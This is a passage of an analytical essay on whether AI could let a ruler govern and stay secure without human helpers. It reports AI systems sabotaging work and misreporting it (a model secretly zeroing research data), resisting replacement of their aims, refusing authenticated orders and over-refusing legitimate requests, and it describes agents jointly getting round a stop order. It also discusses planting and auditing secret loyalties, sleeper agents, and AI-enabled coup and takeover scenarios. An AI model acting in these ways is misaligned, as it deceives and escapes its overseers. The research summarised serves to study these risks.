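An inexpensive second test could help even if the first never improved. If it were also 99% accurate and independent of the first, it would clear all but about one of the 100 innocent officials and would probably still flag all five plotters. The tests would have to use different evidence, because two programs that read the same messages may make the same mistakes, such as taking a joke seriously.

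AI can do some of the checking that Anastasopoulos and Lian say creates a bottleneck when humans do it. In *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek traced a bribe network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, which would have taken three months by hand. If every case took that long, one team investigating 105 officials one after another would need about 26 years by hand, but less than a year with AI. Feldstein and Joshi observe in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the cost of running AI is also falling fast, which makes it cheaper to search bank records, messages and location data.

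The ruler may not need to catch every plotter either, since one who talks can give away the rest. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the false alarms to ten but gives each plotter a 50% chance of escaping notice. If the plotters' chances are independent, the ruler still has a 97% chance of catching at least one of the five. If all five take the same precautions, the system may catch them all or miss them all, and that chance falls towards 50%. The chance of catching an assassin who acts alone is also 50%.

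I therefore think the calibration dilemma is a strong objection to using AI to predict rebellion across a whole country, but a much weaker objection to using it to watch a ruler's senior officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI works well when the authorities already have a suspect, and a ruler can treat every senior official as a suspect.

### Nobody can check the accuracy

It is much harder to see how a ruler would get a test that is 99.99% accurate, or know that it was. To measure how rarely the test flags loyal people, someone has to try it on many thousands of people known to be loyal. Inspectors can confirm a bribe from bank records, but they have no comparable record of loyalty. If the police torture whoever the system flags, innocent people will confess along with the guilty, and engineers will retrain the system on those false confessions.

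Past plots are also a poor guide to new ones, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who use coded language and leave their phones at home. Palace officials could probably evade detection better than most citizens, since some of them would know how the system worked.

Officials can also corrupt the data. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red, which stopped them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. An official with similar access to a loyalty test could make a rival look like a traitor. Better AI would help somewhat. Zero Trust could already spot some fabricated records by comparing sources, but not if the same person had altered all of them.

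### Fewer people to fear

In the assistance stage, a ruler with AI knows more about subordinates but still needs them to act on what the machines find.

In the maintainer stage, the ruler would depend on far fewer people. This would have advantages, since the ruler could know a hundred engineers personally and pay them extremely well. A loyalty test that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag only about one of them. But the engineers would also maintain the test, so if it flagged nobody, only they could explain why.

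Engineers might settle for waivers and cheap mortgages if thousands of others could replace them, but a dozen irreplaceable engineers could demand a real share of power.

They might have to demand it early. Gunitsky spoke in the summer of 2026 to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. Engineers who believed this would know their leverage was about to disappear.

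## Experiments on whether AI systems can be made loyal

Once AI can maintain itself, engineers lose their leverage over the ruler, and the ruler's safety depends on whom the AI serves. A ruler can judge a human guard's loyalty by family, pay and past conduct, but an AI system's loyalty comes from training that the ruler probably did not carry out and may not understand. Researchers have tested how reliable such training is, often by planting hidden aims in AI models and checking whether anyone could find or remove them.

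### Open and secret loyalty

*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above law and institutions. A ruler could demand it openly, but it could also result from careless design. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots would sometimes follow the head of state's illegal orders.

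A secret loyalty is harder to guard against because only the people who planted it know about it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, limits the term to loyalties that somebody caused on purpose. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but it shows that a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it.

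An AI system with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action when given one password, while a system with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its master in every task and choose its own methods. So far researchers have built only narrow loyalties, and nobody knows whether current methods could produce a broad one.

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI among those who might tamper with a model. Insiders already have access to the training systems and data, and a foreign state could recruit one of them.

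### From one generation to the next

AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI, so a secret loyalty could outlast the system that first had it. Forethought describes how this might happen:

1. The head of an AI company replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey only him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation designs its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
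4. An army buys one of the later systems and tests it carefully, but the system is good at passing tests.

Inspecting the army's current software would therefore not be enough, because the ruler would also need to trust the earlier systems that helped build it.

A model can also pass hidden traits to another model without anyone ordering it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, started with models that had secret habits and had learned to deny them. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They collected each model's answers to ordinary chat questions and trained a fresh "student" model on them. The students picked up the habits, and removing the answers that openly displayed a habit made no significant difference. The students could even describe in detail a habit that a single answer cannot show,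 which was to grow more excitable as a conversation went on.

The effect was much weaker when the student came from a different base model. That student was also much smaller, so its size may explain part of the difference.

A model might also resist having its aims changed. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes, but the models began to protect whatever they had learned to identify as "I". Those that identified with their preferences rejected a proposal to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than before the training. When given control over a successor, models with such training tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

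These were choices in written scenarios, and no model could actually stop its own retraining. Still, if a ruler let AI systems design their replacements, the replacements might keep the old systems' aims.

### Trying to remove and find hidden aims

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Training that provoked bad behaviour and then penalised it could teach a model to hide the behaviour better.

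A year later, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden aim could be detected. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden aim. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. All four teams knew there was something to find, which a ruler's inspectors would not.

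*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models, 14 hidden behaviours and an AI investigator in place of human teams. Prasanna and colleagues later used its models. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

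Even these figures overstate how accurate each guess was, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. If only one guess in each successful list was right, a guess made with the best tool had about a 6% chance of being correct. A ruler who acted on such guesses would usually act on a wrong one. But the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

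*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a ruler's problem. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

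Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five levels of advance knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | How often scripted tests revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on the model and the test |
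| Both the politician and the circumstances | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

Once the auditor knows the politician, even a low success rate may be enough, because the auditor can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of revealing it. But Lamerton and Roger also trained models in which the loyalty examples made up only 3% to 12.5% of the data. They succeeded in only two of 450 attempts on those models, even though they knew the politician.

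A model can also appear loyal without any loyalty training. With full knowledge, an automated auditor drew out the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. It got similar answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training.

A ruler's advantage over an ordinary auditor is a short list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger think checking every possible beneficiary under every possible condition would take too much computing. Suppose a ruler suspects ten people, can think of 50 circumstances in which a loyalty might matter, and allows 20 conversations for each combination. That makes 10,000 conversations, which an AI auditor could probably manage. A public inspector with 1,000 possible beneficiaries would need a million. But the short list doesn't help if the culprit is an engineer the ruler has never heard of.

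Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Another AI model rated random samples of 100 conversations for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven conversations the highest rating, and five were poisoned. At about 3%, it gave three the highest rating, and one was poisoned. The samples should contain about twelve and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the check probably missed more than half, although a single confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

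The ruler would first need to get the data from engineers who may be the people under suspicion. Such checks can also fail if the loyalty passes through harmless-looking data, as the habits did in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment.

Prasanna and colleagues propose using this kind of transmission as a test. The student models picked up the secret habits more readily than the tendency to deny them. The original models confessed in 4% to 22% of their answers and the students in 16% to 65%, depending on how strongly the researchers pressed for an answer. The student figures come from whichever point in training produced the most confessions. A ruler who suspected the army's AI could train a student on its answers and question the student instead. The method worked much less well on models trained harder not to confess.

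Most of these experiments used models much less capable than the best of late 2026, with loyalties that researchers had added through brief extra training. More capable models might hide an aim better, but they would also make better auditors. Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internal activity, but they note that simple measurements of such activity have detected sleeper agents.

### Whether good training carries over

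Even if nobody has tampered with the system and the ruler has trained it to be loyal, it has to stay loyal in situations the training did not cover, such as a coup.

Some training carries over to situations it didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct on a test with fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, even though advising someone is a different task from acting in a dilemma oneself. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. A ruler who trained an AI system on mock coups might likewise get one that was loyal in the exercises but not in a real coup.

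Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized much better than others.

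*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that training AI agents for capability alone did not teach them to protect the interests of the person they worked for.

A system can also fail its master by rejecting a genuine order. In *SysAdmin* (2026), researchers interrupted models at work with a security alert telling them to stop. The alert contained the correct authentication code, but GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs because it treated the order as unverified. This is a serious problem for a hidden ruler, who depends on codes and signatures. Making the system accept such orders more readily would help the ruler, but also anyone who had stolen the code.

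Models sometimes undermine work they object to. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly replaced part of a research project's data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. Human officials do much the same when they quietly ignore an order, so a ruler who replaced them with AI might still have the problem.

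In October 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This would give a ruler little reassurance, because an AI system able to run an army would be far more capable than these models.

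### Rules against helping a power grab

Some developers train their models to refuse to help people seize power. Anthropic forbids Claude to help any person or group seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". No user can lift this ban, and in its wider guidance Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse illegitimate power grabs even if Anthropic asks. The company's reasoning is close to La Boétie's. It argues that if AI replaces the people who could once have refused to cooperate, Claude should regard itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse.

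Anthropic lists coups, the persecution of dissidents and the insertion of hidden loyalties as examples of illegitimate conduct. It tells Claude to ask whether power is open and accountable, and says secrecy is often a bad sign. A hidden ruler would therefore look suspicious to Claude even before giving an order. But Anthropic's ban on illegitimate conduct covers only what Claude itself does. A drone that followed the ban would not fire on parliament, but the ban would not require it to defend parliament against other drones.

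In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic processes. It also sets out a chain of command in which its rules override instructions from developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec* explains that the company does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI has since reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

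A chain of command can stop a user from misusing a model, but it protects less against whoever controls the top. A ruler with a copy of the model and engineers who can retrain it could also try to remove the rules.

The rules do not yet make models refuse consistently. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

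The refusal rate of the most compliant model available matters more to a ruler than the average across models. Average refusal rates for requests that would shift power ranged from 1% to 35.1%, depending on the model. The researchers also found no clear sign that models were more likely to refuse to help with a power grab if the user was already dominant. The odds of refusal roughly doubled if the request came from an AI agent, which could make it harder for a ruler to give orders through AI deputies.

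These figures don't measure how often models would help with a coup. The requests did not say how the user meant to take power, and they included fiction and rivalry at work, where refusing may be wrong. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, and the models might answer differently with it on.

Refusals can also help a ruler who already holds power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents models that decline to help people get around unjust or illegitimate rules. In one example, a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees wants to disable a truck's tracking device because a new law has made the work a crime, and the model refuses to help. Such a model might refuse to join a coup, but also refuse to help anyone resist a government that took power in one.

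### Dividing the machines

A ruler who cannot verify any AI system's loyalty has good reason not to depend on just one. Forethought advises democratic governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and a ruler could do the same for self-protection. The effectiveness of this form of counterbalancing, which would use AI systems, would depend on whether they failed independently of one another.

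Suppose a ruler splits the army into three equal forces, any two of which can defeat the third. Each force runs on an AI system with about a 10% chance of being disloyal.

| How the three systems are related | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Different models, with about half the risk from a shared source | 19% | 5.7% |
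| Fully independent models | 27% | 2.8% |

Using independent models cuts the ruler's risk of losing the army from 10% to 2.8%, while using copies of one model doesn't reduce it. The risk would probably be below 2.8%, since two disloyal systems might serve different rivals. But using independent models also makes it more likely that at least one force will be disloyal and that the ruler will have to fight it.

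Full independence would be hard to achieve because developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Prasanna and colleagues found weaker transmission between different base models, which suggests that separate origins give some protection.

Loyal systems can also together defeat an order without any of them intending to. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) works through a hypothetical military computing network run by five AI agents, just after civilian leaders have ordered one program to stop. At the start, no agent can restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In the simplest case, a scheduling agent follows the rules in classifying the program as critical and creating a standby copy, which the stop order does not cover. Another agent, whose job is to keep services running,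 then starts the copy, which the rules also allow.

Sahoo and Shenk assign both agents to the same model lineage, so a single flaw could affect both. They suggest a rule that no agent may act on conditions it created itself. This would increase the number of agents needed to defeat an order, but some combinations would still be unsafe. Their analysis is a worked example on paper, so it cannot show how often real systems would fail this way.

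Unreliable loyalty is also a problem for plotters, because an engineer who has planted a secret loyalty in the army's software cannot openly rehearse the coup. Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty appeared in only about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. If a coup needed two independent systems to change sides, and each had a 70% chance of doing so, it would succeed 49% of the time. If both systems ran on the same model and always acted alike, the chance would be 70%. The ruler is therefore safer if the army runs on several models instead of one.

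But using several models usually means relying on several suppliers or teams of engineers, each with some control over part of the army. If the ruler cannot replace these suppliers and engineers at will, dividing the machines means sharing power with them.

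## Scenarios in which AI does the ruler's work

Researchers study full automation by writing scenarios. They assume, for example, that AI can do the work of every soldier and official, and ask at each step who could still stop a would-be ruler. If nobody could, they have found a weakness that a country might want to fix.

A scenario cannot show how likely its outcome is. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely to happen as described, but also more vivid and therefore easier to believe.

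Forethought compares its argument about AI-enabled coups with the argument about AI takeover. In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seeks power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Anyone who thinks superhuman AI could overpower a country by itself therefore has little reason to think it would be too weak to do so for a human master.

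The comparison does not show that the two events are equally likely. They would also leave different kinds of ruler in charge, because the members of a small group can quarrel, grow old and die.

### Before, during and after a seizure of power

In a study for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, but that AI could end this need. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing.

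In one of the study's scenarios, the US government puts a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge of a national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and uses them to make the AI systems that the armed forces buy secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves uses military robots to take power and declares himself head of state.

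At first, Reeves needs many people. The government has to appoint him and pay for the project, and his researchers have to build the first systems. But he has no plan to seize power at that point, so they have nothing to discover, and a government that looked only for ambitious people would have missed him. He doesn't decide to make the systems secretly loyal to him until he is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and fears what defence officials will do with it. By then he has already replaced the people who might have objected.

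While seizing power, a plotter mainly needs other people not to interfere. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out, so AI could enable a coup before it had replaced every soldier. The remaining soldiers would have to guess which side would win, as in any coup.

The scenario ends when Reeves takes office, promising "a more rational governance structure". If people still repair and retrain the robots, he then has to keep these digital praetorians satisfied. But if the machines maintain themselves, he can replace even the people who helped him, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

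Plotters who already hold high office need fewer helpers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. A president could replace the staff of one department at a time with AI, giving a plausible reason each time, such as saving money, so officers might never have to choose a side.

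Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup or even a plan to take power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work better, organisations that keep people on will lose to those that replace them, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to care what its citizens want. The same competition might also push a ruler to leave more and more decisions to machines.

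In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a quieter version of rule by a few people, in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. The oligarchs share their wealth, keep power to themselves and hide who makes the decisions.

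This arrangement would protect the oligarchs from popular anger, since voters would blame the politicians, but it would protect them less well from one another. Each oligarch would know who the others were, and any of them could make a deal with an elected president, who would still have the formal right to command the army. If the army's AI obeyed the law, that right would give the president real control over the army.

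### An estimate of 23%

Most scenario writers do not say how likely their scenarios are. One exception is *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Doubting either assumption changes the figure. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and AI then has a 50% chance of being this reliable, there is a 40% chance that both assumptions are true, and the risk from those cases is about 9%. The total risk would be somewhat higher, because a small group might also take control with weaker AI.

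nonplus arrived at the 23% by combining gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a problem into parts in this way can reveal inconsistencies in a person's beliefs, but it adds no new evidence about the world, and small disagreements can have large effects. Suppose a group has to overcome four independent obstacles. If it has a 50% chance of overcoming each, its overall chance is 6%. At 60% the overall chance is 13%, and at 70% it is 24%. Nobody knows enough about AI-enabled coups to choose between 50% and 70%, so the post's wide ranges are appropriate.

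The obstacles might not be independent either. A major war could weaken courts, silence the press and hurry the army into buying robots, all at once. Multiplying the chances that each obstacle fails would then understate the danger.

The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. Routes in which a head of government takes part make up over half of the 23%. In the likeliest two, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because that leader would have to overcome the government of the company's home country.

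These two main routes would leave very different rulers in charge. An autocrat whose country took the lead in AI would already have a government, security services and probably a long list of suspected rivals. He would not need a coup at home, and could keep his old coup-proofing methods until machines replaced them. The democratic leader would begin with an AI company as a partner, because the leader would have the legal authority, the company would have the technology, and neither could take power alone.

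The estimate also counts one ruler and a group of 24 as the same outcome. The 24 share power, though only with one another, if each has some control that the others cannot take away, but if one member can remove the other 23 at will, that member rules alone.

The number of rulers might matter to everyone else too. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* observes that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future, and that diversity allows moral trade. If one ruler cared most about protecting wilderness and another about preserving old cities, each could give way on the one they cared about less, and both would be better off. A single ruler would have nobody to trade with, but even under several rulers, people outside the group would still depend on some member happening to care about what they valued.

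Any of these outcomes would be a big change. 80,000 Hours points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

### Who would want joint control

Partners who expect to take power together have to decide whom the AI will obey. It could obey one of them, or each could have a separate system. It could also obey only a committee, so that no member could give it an important order alone.

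If the partners had separate AI systems, they would be in an arms race, because the first to gain a clear lead could disarm the others. A single system that answers to a committee avoids this. It might also enforce a bargain between the partners, which no court can do against a dictator, because a system that commanded the army could refuse any order that broke the bargain.

Partners with modest aims have more reason to choose a committee than zealots do. Suppose five equally strong people can either share control or fight until one has everything and the others have nothing. A partner who wants comfort and safety might think a fifth of the power is 90% as good as all of it, since nobody can spend a fifth of the world's wealth. This partner should fight only with more than a 90% chance of winning. A partner who wants the whole world to follow one religion might think a fifth is only 20% as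 good, and should fight with any chance above 20%.

People who don't know who will end up in power also have a reason to want shared authority. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders should support protections against AI-enabled coups as long as they cannot tell who would benefit from one. This reasoning is strongest early on, because once one person is clearly ahead, he or she has little to gain from a committee unless it secures the help of people who are still needed.

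### Whether joint control would last

A committee that decides everything by majority vote could shrink. Three of five members could order the AI to exclude the other two, and two of the remaining three could then exclude the third. The process would stop at two members, because a majority of two requires both votes.

The three who vote for the first exclusion should foresee the second. If each has a two in three chance of surviving it, a zealot has a two in three chance of half the power, or a third on average, which is better than a fifth. A comfortable partner would do worse, giving up a certain share worth 90% for a two in three chance of one worth perhaps 95%. Three zealots could therefore destroy a committee that the comfortable members wanted to keep.

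The partners could prevent this by requiring unanimous consent to any change of membership. A member might still kill a rival, however, so the committee would also need a rule about deaths.

| What the AI does when a member dies | Who gains from a murder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the dead member's vote | The other members, whose votes now count for more | Members have a reason to kill one another |
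| Gives the vote to an heir the member chose | The heir | Every member has a crown-prince problem |
| Lets the survivors elect a replacement | Any faction that can elect an ally | One faction can gradually fill the committee |
| Stops obeying anyone | Outsiders who want to paralyse the government | A heart attack can shut down the state |

The last rule gives members the strongest reason to protect one another, but it would be impractical for a large committee. If each of 25 members independently had a 2% chance of dying in a given year, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would die and the government would stop.

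Someone also has to build the rules into the AI. If one partner's engineers trained the system, the other partners would have to trust that it had no secret loyalty to that partner, and auditors are still bad at finding such loyalties. Joint control is more believable if every partner has engineers who can inspect the training from the start. A partner who brings only money or legal authority may get a seat on the committee but be unable to tell whether their vote affects what the AI does.

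Delegating day-to-day work creates another danger. A committee of twenty-five cannot approve every order to every drone, so it would have to delegate, probably to one member or to the AI itself. Whoever prepared the questions put to the committee could gain much of its power without breaking a rule, like the executives who steer the Oversight Council in 80,000 Hours' scenario.

A single ruler might still want to require a committee's approval for a few decisions, such as launching a war or retraining the army. A kidnapper would then gain little by capturing the ruler, and the ruler could not start a war in a rage. But if the ruler could cancel this requirement without the committee, a kidnapper could force the ruler to do so, so full protection would require the ruler to give up some power permanently.

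### Assassins in an automated state

A committee or an obedient army helps against coups, but neither stops an assassin. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that AI could make killing much easier. If intelligent drones could quickly hunt down anyone anywhere, a country might need AI-run surveillance and drone police to keep murder and assassination under control.

A ruler with decisive AI power would have the best of these defences and would depend on them completely. If the machines failed, human bodyguards would be too slow to replace them. Hiding might not help much either, since the same technology would be good at finding people. In the worst case, a foreign state that could not win a war could still build one drone that got past the defences.

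But killing the ruler might achieve less than it used to. Forethought argues that coup leaders could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. In this situation, called lock-in, a ruler's aims stay in force indefinitely, even after the ruler's death.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), treats succession as the main weakness of totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao kept their systems harsh until they died, but their successors had different priorities and relaxed them. Caplan worried that new technology could remove this weakness, for example by greatly extending a ruler's life. A ruler with decisive AI power might also be able to take control of the whole world. Caplan thought this would help a totalitarian state last longer, because its people and officials would have no freer or richer country to compare it with.

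Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) how AI could preserve aims without keeping the ruler alive. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. AI systems could hold a detailed record of somebody's values, including how to apply them to difficult cases, instead of a short written creed.
2. Computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors in it, so the record need not fade or change as it passes from one generation to the next.
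3. If the working systems began to drift from their original aims, unchanged copies could detect this and replace them.
4. If the institution that ran these systems were stronger than all its rivals together, nobody outside could force it to change.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly much longer, if people first learn how to give AI the aims they intend. They do not predict that anyone will set up such an institution.

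### Who speaks for a dead ruler

Copying a ruler's instructions exactly doesn't necessarily preserve their meaning when circumstances change. Suppose a ruler orders that the country's farming villages must never disappear, and a century later the climate has made farming there impossible. The AI could move the villages, build greenhouses over them or pay people to pretend to farm. The ruler might have liked some of these options and hated others.

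A human council could decide such cases, but its members would then have much of the ruler's power. They could favour interpretations that suited them, and would have some of the leverage that senior clerics have in a religious state. A plotter could gain control by joining or influencing the council, without having to defeat the army.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose preserving the mind that holds the values, rather than only a text. An AI system that knew the ruler well could judge each case as the ruler would have. This removes the council, but somebody or something still has to choose which questions the system receives and how to phrase them. If the first answer is inconvenient, they can ask again in slightly different words. Unless the AI controls this process itself, whoever does control it has a form of rule in the dead ruler's name.

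Lock-in would discourage assassins who hoped to change the system, but it could give other people a new motive to kill the ruler. Because a living ruler could still change the instructions, a minister who liked them and heard that a change was coming would have a reason to act before it happened. The ruler could reduce this danger by keeping the instructions secret, but then the instructions could not deter anyone.

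A ruler who mainly wants to stay alive may prefer machines that stop working when the ruler dies, so that everyone who depends on them wants the ruler to live. But foreign enemies would then gain much more by killing the ruler, and the ruler could not leave working machines to a successor.

### Whether anyone could get that far

All these scenarios begin with a group that controls overwhelming force or is about to. A group may not be able to reach that point. AI that writes excellent plans still needs factories, weapons and electricity, and governments already have armies. A company that started to build its own army would attract attention long before it was ready.

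The export order that cut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026 gives this doubt some support. It is roughly how nonplus expects a government to deal with a company that becomes too powerful. Linch, a reader of Cotra's article, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies and have the executive branch decide what frontier AI is trained to do.

Cotra would probably answer such doubts by pointing to how fast AI could advance. The leading companies are now only a few months apart. If AI began to accelerate its own development enormously, a lead of a few months could be the difference between AI that people can control and AI that nothing else can match. Law enforcement and the military might then rely wholly on one company's AI for protection, even against that AI. If it were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect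 be staffed by double agents. A company could also keep its best AI to itself and develop new weapons.

But the doubt applies mainly to outsiders. A head of government already runs the state, so he or she does not have to build a rival army or avoid the state's attention. Nationalisation would stop a company's leader from seizing power, but it would also give the head of government the means to do so. This is one reason to take nonplus's ranking seriously even if the 23% is far from right.

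Cotra proposes two rules to stop any company from gaining decisive AI power. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would check compliance with both rules. If the first rule worked, no company could gain decisive power through exclusive access to better AI, because its opponents could buy the same AI. The second rule would not stop a ruler who could also change the law.

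### Rulers as puppets

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raises a different objection in *Nexus* (2024), that a dictatorship might be easier for AI to take over than a democracy. The AI might need to manipulate only one suspicious person, rather than get round a parliament, courts, newspapers and local governments. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control what information reached him. For a time Sejanus was close to ruling the empire.

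Tiberius eventually learned what was happening, and Sejanus was executed. But Tiberius had other people who could write to him and other officers who could make an arrest. A ruler who had replaced everybody with one AI system would have neither. Hiding would make this worse, because a hidden ruler sees even less of the country firsthand.

The estimate by nonplus, like most discussions of lock-in, assumes AI that does what its controllers intend. Such AI would by definition not deceive its ruler, but a ruler cannot simply assume that an AI is like this. Forethought does not rely on the assumption, and allows that a coup might succeed with AI that only pretended to be loyal, until the AI seized power for itself. In the story about Reeves, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Forethought does not present this as a trick, but Reeves would have no good way of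 finding out whether it was one.

Having two AI armies check each other might not protect a ruler. Cotra suggests that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. If the armies of two hostile states could do that, two armies belonging to the same ruler could too.

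The ruler could also lose control without any deception. An official who has repeatedly accepted good advice from the AI may stop reading it closely, and a ruler who rejected the AI's advice might fall behind one who followed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face such pressure. A ruler with decisive power has no serious rivals and so could take the time to check the AI's advice, but would have to keep checking even when nothing seemed to be going wrong.

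The obvious protection would be a few other people with independent sources of information. They would need the right to see the raw evidence and enough security to tell the ruler unwelcome things. If the ruler could dismiss them at will, they might flatter the ruler or agree with the machine. Harari's warning is therefore one of the better arguments for real power-sharing under full automation, since it gives the ruler a selfish reason to want people the ruler cannot remove. But those people would also be well placed to turn the machines against the ruler.

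### Whether a secure ruler would be generous

A ruler with nothing to fear might still share power out of kindness. Optimists argue that much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear, greed and ignorance. Kings who lost their thrones often lost their lives, landowners who treated serfs well had less money, and famines under dictators came partly from officials who were too frightened to report the truth. A ruler with perfect security, almost unlimited wealth and an honest AI adviser would have none of these problems. Making everybody rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, and most people would prefer others to be happy if it cost them nothing. Over decades, the ruler might also listen to critics and become a better person.

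Pessimists think the difference in power matters more than the ruler's circumstances. King Leopold II was a fairly good ruler for Belgians and a monstrous one for the Congolese, who had no way to hold him to account. Optimists can reply that Leopold needed Congolese labour to get rubber, while a ruler with AI workers would not need anyone's labour. But rulers have also mistreated people they did not need, as the United States did when it took Native American land. A ruler might also reject an honest adviser in favour of an AI that agreed with everything. And if several rulers competed, those who spent the least on their subjects might win.

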